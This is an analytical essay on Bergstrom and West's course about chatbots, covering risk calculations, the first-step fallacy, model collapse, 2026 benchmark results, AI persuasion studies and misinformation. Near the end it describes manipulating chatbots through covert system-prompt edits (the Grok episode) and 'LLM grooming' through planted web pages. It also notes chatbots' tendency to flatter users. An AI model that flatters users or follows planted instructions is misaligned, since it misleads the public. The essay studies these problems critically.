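Photo location also fits poorly with the rest of the ninth lesson, whose principle is that language models "are not information retrieval systems". Bergstrom and West nonetheless present o3's success as an example of what can power such a system. A better rule would distinguish between a model that answers from memory and one that enlarges the picture, looks up landmarks and computes distances, as o3 did for the bridge.

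*Bullshit Machines for Bullshit Work*, the thirteenth lesson, suggests using chatbots for pointless tasks, such as writing reports that nobody will read. In January 2026 the authors added that they use chatbots to navigate large corporate and government websites, for instance to find out where to appeal a parking ticket in Philadelphia. They are warier of letting a program act for them. One of them spent ninety minutes trying to cancel a service contract and would have liked to delegate the job, but he imagines the company's system selling his program the most expensive plan. They expect an arms race between customers' and companies' programs and would prefer consumer protection laws.

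### Poisonous mushrooms and doggie passports

In the eighth lesson, *Poisonous Mushrooms and Doggie Passports*, Bergstrom and West distinguish good uses of chatbots from bad ones by asking how much is at stake and whether the user can check the answer easily and safely.

They consider chatbots a bad choice when the stakes are high and the answers are hard to check. Sellers on Amazon have offered error-ridden, AI-written guides to identifying mushrooms, and a man on Reddit claimed that a family had gone to hospital after using one. A veterinary chatbot recommended euthanasia for a dog with diarrhea, and the owner complied. This became known because the company's chief executive boasted in a lecture about how persuasive the chatbot was. We can't tell from either case how often such things happen, and the first rests on an anonymous post. Checking for these two conditions would also not have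 helped the family if they didn't know that a machine had written their book.

Bergstrom and West give an example of when they would use a chatbot. They wanted to know whether a dog needs health records or a passport to travel from the United States to Canada. They would not trust ChatGPT's own answer, so they asked it for links to official sources, and it gave them a Canadian government page with the rules. They think language models can suggest what to try but should not tell people what to do.

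A small calculation makes the test more exact. Let D be the time it takes to do the task without a chatbot, C the time it takes to ask and check, p the chance that the answer is wrong, m the chance that the check misses a wrong answer, and H the harm of a missed error, also measured in time. If the check catches an error, the user has to do the task the old way after all. The expected cost is then

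*Cost of using the chatbot = C + p × (1 − m) × D + p × m × H*

and the chatbot is worth using when this is less than D. In the table, p is 0.2, roughly the share of answers with serious accuracy problems in the EBU audit. The other numbers, in minutes, are invented for illustration.

| Task | D | C | m | H | Cost with chatbot | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's papers, opening the official link | 30 | 5 | 0.02 | 600 | 13 | Yes |
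| Dog's papers, trusting the answer | 30 | 0 | 1 | 600 | 120 | No |
| Code to import a data file, read before running | 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 600 | 15 | Yes |
| Identifying a wild mushroom to eat | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 10,008 | No |

The first two rows are for the same question put to the same chatbot. Most of the difference comes from opening the link, which people seldom do. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults' browsing, only 1 percent of Google searches with an AI summary led to a click on a link in the summary, according to 404 Media's *Google’s AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain*. Many of those searches were no doubt trivial, but being able to check an answer makes it no safer if nobody does.

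Better models would change some of these conclusions. If the error rate fell to 5 percent, trusting the answer about the dog would lose you 30 minutes on average, the same time it takes to look up the rules unaided. Below about 1 percent, checking the answer would no longer be worth the five minutes. For the mushroom, the error rate would have to fall from one in five to about one in 2,000 before consulting the chatbot was better than a half-hour trip to a shop. Bergstrom and West's test doesn't take the error rate into account, so it could become too strict for dog passports as models improve, though it would still work for mushrooms.

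Expertise lowers m, and Bergstrom and West warn that asking a chatbot is riskier the less one knows about the subject. But expertise is not complete protection. They cite a study in which radiologists made much worse diagnoses when working with an inaccurate AI. Seeing a wrong answer first can apparently make an expert more likely to miss the error.

The test is hardest to apply to code. In the eighth lesson, Bergstrom and West originally recommended asking for a short program and seeing whether it worked. In March 2025, after a reader named Stefan Ciobaca objected, they added that the user should first read and understand the code, because it could erase data or introduce malware. This is sound advice for programmers, but the untrained users celebrated in the fourth lesson cannot read Python, so following it would keep them from running even a harmless program like the Space Invaders game.

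The calculation suggests a compromise between the two lessons. If the game is worth an hour to someone who can't read the code, asking for it takes five minutes, and losing the files on the computer would be as bad as losing 100 hours, then running the program is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 110 such programs would destroy the files. The user can't know that rate, but can make it nearly irrelevant by running the game on a computer that holds no valuable files. The rule against running code one doesn't understand matters most when the program can reach valuable data.

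### When other people bear the harm

In the fifteenth lesson, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Stupidity*, Bergstrom and West reject several uses of AI, including a New York City chatbot that told landlords how to defraud renters, a transcription system that made up text in medical records, software that writes police reports from body-camera audio, and unregulated chatbots that offer teenagers mental health support. They compare the enthusiasm for such systems to a motorist's awe at a dog that plays checkers, whose owner is unimpressed because he beats it two games out of three.

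They say that in every case people have overestimated what a language model can do, but the cases are more varied than that. A Stanford expert submitted sworn testimony with fake citations from ChatGPT. He could have looked up each reference in a few minutes, just as a user could check the doggie-passport answer by opening the link. Another case on the list is deciding which federal jobs are essential from workers' short summaries of their activities. There is no source to check those decisions against, and a better model would not supply one.

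Bergstrom and West tell readers to ask what the alternatives are, how well they perform, how the system might fail and how much harm failure would do. The calculation above uses nearly the same factors, but it assumes that the person who saves the time also suffers the harm. In most of the cases they reject, someone else is harmed. The city saves on staff and the renter is cheated, or the hospital saves on typing and the patient has a false record. They also point out that some companies replace human support with AI to cut costs and don't care whether it works. For such a company, a chatbot is worth using at almost any error rate, unless a regulator, a court or a customer makes the company pay for the mistakes.

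## Predictions that language models will keep improving

Bergstrom and West warn against counting on better models to fix the unreliability of today's chatbots. *The First-Step Fallacy*, the sixteenth lesson of their course, opens with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that by 2026 or 2027 there will be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Bergstrom and West then mimic enthusiasts who admit that language models can't yet do math or write quality scientific papers but say they will only get better. These enthusiasts also admit that the models hallucinate, but say researchers are working on a fix. They concede that the models haven't reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across the board, but tell doubters to wait another six months.

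Bergstrom and West call it the first-step fallacy to conclude from surprisingly large recent progress that even greater progress in the near future is inevitable. They predict that language models will improve "somewhat", but they think the architecture has fundamental limits and expect serious problems soon as developers run out of human writing to train on. They could be right about the fallacy even if their prediction is wrong.

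### A fallacy from machine translation

The lesson doesn't cover the history of the idea, which began with the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working full time on machine translation, and by 1958 there were about 250 (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024, *Machine Translation*). He came to think that his colleagues had fooled themselves. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he complained that they would not give up their "pet idea" of a machine that translates well without human help. In the better-known 1960 version, quoted in Asia Times (2020), he called this "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future" and regretted that it had kept people from settling for partly automated systems. Funders cut their support drastically in 1966.

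Bar-Hillel later generalized the complaint. He said that when researchers get a computer to do something for the first time, they assume the rest is a technical exercise, even though going from nothing to a little is a much smaller step than going from a little to doing the thing well.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who made the fallacy famous, thought this was too generous. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. A man who climbs a hill has no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. One of Dreyfus's cases was STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English by cutting sentences at cues such as "times" and "equals" and turning the pieces into equations. Its author, Daniel Bobrow, called it a first step toward communicating with computers in ordinary language. Yet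 STUDENT read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Dreyfus also noted that after five years nobody had produced the more general system that Bobrow had promised.

Bar-Hillel's objection is about how hard the later steps are, and Dreyfus's is about whether they go in the right direction. Bergstrom and West's objection is the most modest of the three and the easiest to defend, because they reject only the assumption that fast progress must continue.

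Machine translation has succeeded more than a story about fallacies would suggest. Centrone and colleagues illustrate the old difficulty with "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program that takes one sentence at a time may well give the French word for the bird. A statistical system can learn that "duck" near "football" usually means the movement, and a language model processes both sentences together. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of language models in translation calls Dreyfus's critique into question, at least judged by behavior alone. Bergstrom and West seem to agree, writing in their teaching notes for the lesson on the first-step fallacy that Douglas Adams's babelfish, an imaginary universal translator, "has become reality".

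Bar-Hillel was still right about the programs of his day and of the next few decades. Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy fits such cases. The alchemists failed to make gold from lead, and people managed it three hundred years later only by working on the atomic nucleus instead of using chemistry. A warning of this kind can therefore be right about one method but give little evidence of when, or whether, another will succeed.

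### Why they expect limits

Bergstrom and West give several reasons to think the current approach will stop producing improvements. One is that the training data lacks extreme events. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who observes that a self-driving car with millions of miles of training can still crash into an overturned truck, whereas a person on their first driving lesson would know to stop. People cope with unfamiliar situations because they have a general idea of how the world works, and Bergstrom and West doubt that a system without one can do the same. They conclude that a human will have to stay in the loop.

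Another reason is a trade-off between breadth and depth. When developers train one model on many languages, its performance in each language suffers, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Bergstrom and West extend this to tasks in general and expect that a narrower model, trained on selected data, will probably beat a general chatbot at any particular job. Centrone and colleagues report evidence for this from 2024, when systems built for translation often did better than ChatGPT on short and medium-length texts, though worse on long ones. But this trade-off limits a model of a given size. If languages compete for space inside the model, a bigger model has more room for all of them, and it may overtake an older specialized model while remaining general.

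Of their reasons for doubt, Bergstrom and West discuss model collapse at most length. More and more of the text on the internet comes from language models, so future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Bergstrom and West compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, and so on a hundred times until the page looks like television static. They reproduce a demonstration by Aatish Bhatia of The New York Times, in which an AI that draws digits is trained on its own drawings. After thirty rounds, the threes, fours and eights have blurred toward one common shape. Language models trained in this way produce repetitive nonsense. Developers could exclude machine-written text if they could reliably detect it, but the leading companies had not built watermarks into their products when Bergstrom and West wrote the lesson.

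How much damage this does depends on how much human writing remains in the mixture. Suppose that each new model produces some unusual kind of material, such as a dialect phrase, only 90 percent as often as the phrase occurs in its training text. Call the human share of that text *h*, and let *x* be the rate at which the previous model used the phrase, compared with people. The next model's rate is then

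*0.9 × (h + (1 − h) × x)*

Without human text in the mixture, the rate shrinks by a tenth each time and approaches zero, but any fixed amount of human text eventually stops the decline. The 90 percent figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it.

| Human share of the training text | Rate after 10 models | Rate after 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 4% |
| 10% | 54% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
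| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Bhatia's digits belong in the top row. Companies that train chatbots belong somewhere below it, because the text people wrote before 2022 still exists and developers can choose what to include. Losing half of the unusual material would still do serious harm, especially to small languages and minority ways of speaking. So model collapse is a good reason to protect human writing, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

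The quality of training material generated by a model also depends on whether anyone checks it first. Centrone and colleagues mention AlphaProof, a system that combines learning by trial and error with symbolic reasoning, which did very well in advanced mathematics at a time when they judged language models rather poor at genuine reasoning. Where a computer can verify answers, as it can with formal proofs, developers can make new training material without copying errors into it, but no such checker exists for history or medical advice.

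Bergstrom and West also point out that machine-made pages make web search less reliable for today's models. In January 2025 they asked Google how much $50 an hour comes to in a year. The answer is $104,000 at forty hours a week, but Google's AI Overview gave an average of $67,254. That figure came from a page on the job site ZipRecruiter that equated it with $32 an hour. The site also estimated salaries for a "modern day oracle" ($127,184) and a "bullshit machine" ($53,313). This is a fair criticism of Google, though Bergstrom and West say they can't tell whether a language model had any part in ZipRecruiter's figures.

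### Scores and capacities

In *Hard to understand, harder to fix*, the fifth lesson, Bergstrom and West argue that large language models are harder to fix than ordinary programs. Programmers can debug an ordinary program because somebody wrote each instruction for a purpose. A learning algorithm writes its own program, and in a large language model the result is about a trillion numbers that interact in ways nobody planned. Developers have no faulty line to find, so they can only play "Whac-A-Mole", patching one flaw after another. Bergstrom and West think that eliminating fabrications may be "outright impossible".

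Developers can reduce a fault that they don't fully understand, since training a model to decline more questions removes many wrong answers. Ignorance of how the models work weakens predictions of their limits as well as predictions of improvement. If nobody can explain how they came to translate Old English into modern Italian, an example from the lesson, then nobody is in a good position to say what a larger or differently trained model will be unable to do. To establish the "fundamental limits" they claim, Bergstrom and West would need the understanding that they say is missing.

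In their teaching notes for the fifth lesson, Bergstrom and West point out that doing well on an instrument, the psychologists' term for a set of questions designed to measure a capacity, is different from having the capacity. They illustrate this in the next lesson with a test for five-year-olds. Nancy hides a candy bar in her purse and leaves without paying. William pockets a pencil, forgets about it, pays for two books and leaves. A child who says that Nancy did something worse probably understands intention, but a language model may give the same answer because the question, or one very like it, was in its training text, or because it can work out which answer people expect.

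Critics writing in Communications of the ACM guessed that Kosinski's study of whether language models understand other people's beliefs had used materials from two classic papers on child development. Scientific articles had cited those papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments, so the models may have encountered the tests in training. Another team has since given a broad set of psychological tests to 1,907 people and several models, including GPT-4, according to IEEE Spectrum. Comparison with people makes the scores easier to interpret, but doubt remains because a person and a program can reach the same score in different ways.

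The distinction matters most when the capacity lies behind the answers, as moral feeling or sympathy does, and less when people want the answer itself. Someone who needs a theorem proved doesn't much mind how it was done, as long as the proof is correct.

On 13 February 2025, after readers objected, Bergstrom and West replaced their early claim that language models "don't engage in logical reasoning" with the statement that the models "don't reason the way that people do". They explained in the *Changelog* that they still believed the original claim was true of basic models. They could have looked for a definition of reasoning that excluded models with a chain of thought, but they were not eager to defend the claim that way.

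That was the right decision, since a definition written to exclude machines would have made the claim true but uninformative. But the new claim, that the models reason differently from people, is almost impossible to refute, whereas a test could have refuted the old claim that they don't reason logically. Bergstrom and West also haven't made the change consistently. They still write in their third lesson that language models "don't have the capacity to think through problems logically", and the *Changelog* lists no revision of the fifth or sixteenth lesson up to its entry of 15 September 2026.

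### The list in October 2026

The lesson's list of shortcomings is about twenty months old, and mathematics has changed most since then. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch later corrected errors in the collection and published a second version of Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the second version, missing one problem. It then solved that problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

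Unlike exam problems, research problems don't have known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all written by a model that is not available to the public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is correct, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and no program can judge whether the result is interesting. The manuscripts without Lean proofs are much less certain. OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, and The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow the standard procedure. Mathematicians will need months to check the manuscripts,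 but even if many turn out to be wrong, the claim that language models "can't do math" is no longer true.

The items on scientific papers and hallucination have not been overturned so clearly. Scientists disagree about whether language models write good papers. On several tests, chatbots give fewer wrong answers than they used to, but they still give some, often with confidence.

AGI is harder to judge because people don't agree on what would count. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month as the course. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.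 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. The measure is also generous, since a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing Chiang's worry about unfamiliar situations. Its interactive environments come without instructions, so players have to work out what to do, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information the model has in its context. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores. Both are much higher than one would expect if these systems were in principle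 unable to handle novelty. They don't settle the case of the overturned truck, because a mistake in a puzzle does no harm and the puzzles, however strange, have fixed rules.

ARC Prize says it does not claim Astra is AGI. Enthusiasts asked for another six months in February 2025. Three times that long has now passed, and whether the goal has been reached is still disputed. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

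### The fallacy and the forecast

Bergstrom and West are right that past success does not make future success inevitable. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was badly wrong. But the charge of fallacy only applies to people who say that improvement is inevitable. Someone who says that models will probably be better next year, because they have improved every year so far, is making an ordinary inference from experience, which may turn out to be wrong but is not a fallacy.

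The forecast has held up less well. Bergstrom and West expected models to improve "somewhat", but in fourteen months they went from solving about 5 percent of Tier 4 problems to solving all of them, which is a larger improvement even allowing for the change of problems. Their warning that serious trouble would come "soon" gives no date, so it cannot strictly be proved wrong, but there is no sign of that trouble in these results.

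They also encourage readers to think by analogy. The lesson ends with the question of what other technologies were "just around the corner" and where they are now. This question brings failures to mind, because people remember the phrase for the things that never came. A student who considered machine translation in 1960 would have put it on the list of failures. Measured trends are better evidence than such a list, and Dreyfus's argument supports this. His case against the programs of the 1960s rested partly on their record of years without the promised advances. Anyone who accepts that argument has to accept a record of progress as evidence too.

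Trends can also mislead, because a curve approaching a ceiling can look exponential until it begins to bend, so they are more reliable over short distances. METR's figures rose from one hour to sixteen, which is four doublings. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time. At that pace, going from sixteen hours to a forty-hour week would take a little over five months, a modest extension of what METR has already seen. Going from sixteen hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or about 28 months. That forecast assumes that the trend will continue for longer than it has yet lasted on this scale, and that year-long tasks differ from day-long tasks only in length. Bar-Hillel's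 warning about later steps applies fully to this forecast.

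## Cheap falsehood and its effect on public debate

Bergstrom and West's warnings about public debate don't depend on language models improving, because the models of early 2025 were already good enough for people who need convincing text and don't care whether it is true. The warnings start from Brandolini's law, named after the programmer who proposed it, which holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Bergstrom and West were teaching the law well before today's chatbots, in the first lecture of their course Calling Bullshit in March 2017.

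In the second lesson of the 2025 course, Bergstrom and West argue that generative AI has made bullshit much easier to produce but no easier to clean up. By their estimate, posting to a hundred social media accounts used to take a propagandist an afternoon, a disingenuous opinion piece took a day or two, and a convincing fake scientific paper could take a month. A language model can now do any of these in seconds. They conclude that there will be more bullshit.

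Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that writing a falsehood takes one hour and refuting it takes ten, and that propagandists work 100 hours a week and fact-checkers 500. Then writing a falsehood becomes a hundred times faster, while both groups keep working the same hours.

| Case | Hours to write one | Hours to refute one | Written | Refuted | Left unrefuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
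| Before AI | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Writing 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 |
| Refuting also 10 times cheaper | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Refuting also 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refuting also 200 times cheaper | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The second row represents Bergstrom and West's argument, in which refuting a falsehood now takes a thousand times as much effort as producing one. In the fourth row, AI has helped those who produce falsehoods and those who refute them equally. The ratio is back to ten to one and fact-checkers again refute half of the falsehoods, but a hundred times as many remain unrefuted as before.

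The table counts every text as a new falsehood. If the 10,000 texts are rewordings of the same 100 claims, fact-checkers still have only 100 claims to check and can still refute 50 of them. The table also ignores how many people read each text, and most texts on the internet have hardly any readers. So making falsehoods easier to write does harm only if the new ones reach people and change what they believe, and if refuting them doesn't become easier too. Bergstrom and West mostly assume that these conditions hold, but other researchers have measured parts of them.

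### What has reached voters

Bergstrom and West begin their seventh lesson, *From Voice Cloning to Shrimp Jesus*, with a computer-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread on 22 May 2023. They report that US stock exchanges lost half a trillion dollars within minutes. The falsehood was easy to refute because anyone near the building could see that it was undamaged, so prices soon recovered.

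Other cases in the lesson are frauds. A lawyer told the US Senate about a scammer who cloned his son's voice and phoned him, urgently asking for $9,000 for bail. Thieves used a deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, to take $25 million from a company through one of its finance workers. These serious crimes harm their victims more than public debate. Bergstrom and West also suggest that a deepfake may have altered the result of a Slovak election, which they date to 2024. The well-known recording, however, circulated just before the September 2023 election, and its effect on the vote is conjecture.

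The lesson's other concern is the "liar's dividend". Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can call it a deepfake. Counting deepfakes would not measure this harm, because it can occur even when few exist, as long as people know about them.

Bergstrom and West also count "AI slop" as bullshit, including the pictures of Jesus covered in shrimp that people post to collect clicks. They call these pictures bullshit "in the precise sense of our definition", but that definition requires an intention to appear authoritative or persuasive. People who post the pictures aren't trying to look authoritative, and they only want to persuade viewers to stop scrolling.

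According to the *Changelog*, on 15 September 2026 they added a link to a story about Russian campaigns that use deepfake videos of celebrities to influence US elections. The story is evidence that propagandists think the method is worth trying, but it doesn't establish whether the method changes votes.

Measurements of ordinary campaigning show a modest amount of AI content. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, gathered the websites, X posts and emails they could find for 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Their detection software flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images as AI-made. In state legislative and US House races, the amount rose significantly from 2024 to 2025. Campaigns almost never disclosed their use of AI. One website carried a disclosure, and none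 of the 505 flagged images the researchers inspected did.

The figure for images is less reliable than the one for text. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had classified as AI-made. False alarms made up 5.2 percent of all the pictures, or roughly one in ten of those that were not AI-made. At that rate the detector would have flagged more than 6.1 percent of campaign images even if no candidate had used AI. It also missed about a third of the AI-made pictures, so the true share could be higher or lower than 6.1 percent.

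The study also doesn't measure falsehood, because a candidate's AI-written biography may be accurate. Most state laws on AI in elections cover only "materially deceptive" content, so they don't apply to this material. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in AI use between candidates who campaigned under such laws and those who didn't, though candidates for federal office used slightly less.

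Several researchers think the alarm is greater than the evidence supports. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that during the 2024 elections, people used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected. Simon, Altay and Mercier had given a reason in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that supply was never the main limit because people who want misinformation already find plenty of it and most other people see little. On their view, most of the 9,950 unrefuted texts in the table would go unread.

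This objection to counting texts is strong, but it deals less well with a tactic that Bergstrom and West call the falsehood firehose in *Democracy*, the eighteenth lesson. Its users put out masses of contradictory claims to exhaust people, not to convince them of any one claim. *Generative Propaganda* documents efforts to dominate a discussion by volume, and warns that a focus on deception obscures them. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research finding that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a candidate. Studies of belief in particular lies would miss these effects.

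The reassuring evidence comes from elections up to 2025. Advertisers have since spent nearly $80 million to air AI ads for the 2026 US elections, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count that Gueorguieva and colleagues quote.

### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can argue with each person separately, unlike a post, which has to work on everyone who sees it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with a total audience of 6,923 people.

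In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

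| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points over the control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

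The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

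These results support Bergstrom and West's argument better than anything in their own lessons on public debate. Assuming a claim takes five minutes to check, checking 37 takes about three hours, or 13 times as long as the conversation. That is close to the order of magnitude in Brandolini's law, and the listener has to do the checking. But 13 group averages can't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the people.

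The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments rated the proposals a second time, most of them ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations was also no longer detectable after four and a half months.

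A two-point shift would matter in a close election if a campaign could produce it in everyone, but this would be difficult. The participants were paid to sit through the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. They also note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Labels may not offer much protection, since earlier research found that marking a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

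Bergstrom and West also warn that a propagandist could buy personal data from brokers and have a language model write a separate message for each target. The evidence on whether tailoring helps is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 study led by Hackenburg in which personalization added little and the number of facts in the messages mattered most. If the 2025 study is right, the danger comes more from a model's ability to produce claims fluently than from the personal data.

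### Chatbots as debunkers

Bergstrom and West's claim that refuting bullshit takes as much effort as ever is the weakest part of their argument. They seem less sure of it in their guide for instructors, where they suggest asking students whether generative AI can be good at cleaning up bullshit or only at creating it.

One experiment is partly encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot then argued against each person's version over three rounds of conversation, using evidence chosen to answer it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how such conversations work and, as its title suggests, attributes their effect to facts.

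Costello and other colleagues reported in January 2026, in a paper that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot moves people toward true or false beliefs depends on who gives it instructions.

Checking claims, like making arguments, now takes less effort. To count the claims in their conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system that picked out each claim and searched the web to verify it. Such a system makes mistakes, but it checks thousands of claims that no human team would have had time for. The table's fourth row, where writing and refuting both become much easier, is therefore more realistic than its second.

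Corrections are still hard to deliver. People see false posts without asking for them, but a debunking chatbot can help only if a believer is willing to describe the belief to it. The participants in the conspiracy experiment did so because researchers had recruited them. Chatbots have made refutations easy to write but have not done much to make people seek them out.

### Owners and planted text

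In public arguments on X, people now ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a post is true. This gives xAI a say in what counts as refuted.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers to unrelated questions. *Grok’s MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows How Generative AI can be Weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025) calls this a debunked conspiracy theory and notes that it echoed views Musk had voiced in public. In one reply, Grok described the genocide as something "I'm instructed to accept as real". A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but two outside experts also told 404 Media that xAI might be adding hidden text to users' questions, according to The Present Age. Developers routinely use such text, called a system prompt, to shape a chatbot's answers. xAI then said that someone had changed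 Grok's prompt without authorization.

Bergstrom and West use the Grok episode to show that people who trust chatbots are vulnerable to a few powerful actors who "may have an interest in pushing fringe narratives". (The *Changelog* dates the addition of this example to 9 May 2025, five days before the episode, so that date must be wrong.) The episode shows that a small change to hidden instructions can alter what a chatbot tells the public about politics, but not that Musk or xAI's management ordered the change. The change was so clumsy that users noticed at once. A company that wanted to steer opinion would do better to adjust the emphasis of answers on relevant subjects, which nobody could detect from a few odd replies. Bergstrom and West's concern is reasonable, but the Grok episode is an example of steering that failed.

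They see DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone can download and run, as a possible check on the owners' control. It reportedly cost about $6 million to train, compared with around $100 million for leading models. But a propagandist can download R1 too, and no company can monitor how he uses it.

Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot by publishing masses of text for future models to learn from. Bergstrom and West call this "LLM grooming" and write that such campaigns are already under way. This could work because pretraining favors widely repeated myths. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. But chatbots that repeat its stories may have found them by searching the web while answering, rather than learned them in training. On an obscure subject, the planted pages may be nearly all there is to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in the Harvard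 Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, concludes that web search is the more convincing explanation. If so, developers can reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which sites chatbots may search, without retraining their models.

Some AI-written text pollutes the web without any political aim. In February 2025, Bergstrom and West described the case of a Texas A&M professor who found AI-written news stories that referred to interviews she had never given and quoted things she had never said. They fear that such stories will fill search results and train later models until people have no reliable way to tell what is true, which they call an "existential risk to democracy". The professor's case happened, but the rest is a forecast, and it assumes that neither developers nor readers will favor sources with a record of accuracy.

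### Individually tailored answers

In the seventeenth lesson, *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West discuss chatbots that learn a user's interests and beliefs and repackage the internet to suit them. The title refers to the 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television show. They argue that social media sorted people into a few competing filter bubbles, and that personalized chatbots would put each person in a separate one. The chatbots' tendency to flatter would make matters worse. Without a common understanding of the world, a society could not make good collective decisions.

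Bergstrom and Ogbunu, his co-author on the Undark essay, had made the argument earlier in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*. They imagine an Ohio State football fan who gets articles, podcasts and conspiracy theories about rival teams that a machine has written for that fan alone. Because a new article costs almost nothing to produce, the company has no reason to show the same one to two people, so even two Ohio State fans would have incompatible ideas of college football.

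This is their most speculative route to harm, and they acknowledge that personalized AI may not take off. So far it doesn't seem to work very well. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) describes a test with 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgments. The models treated two to three times too many user attributes as relevant. People rated the personalized answers no better than generic ones, although language models acting as judges rated them highly.

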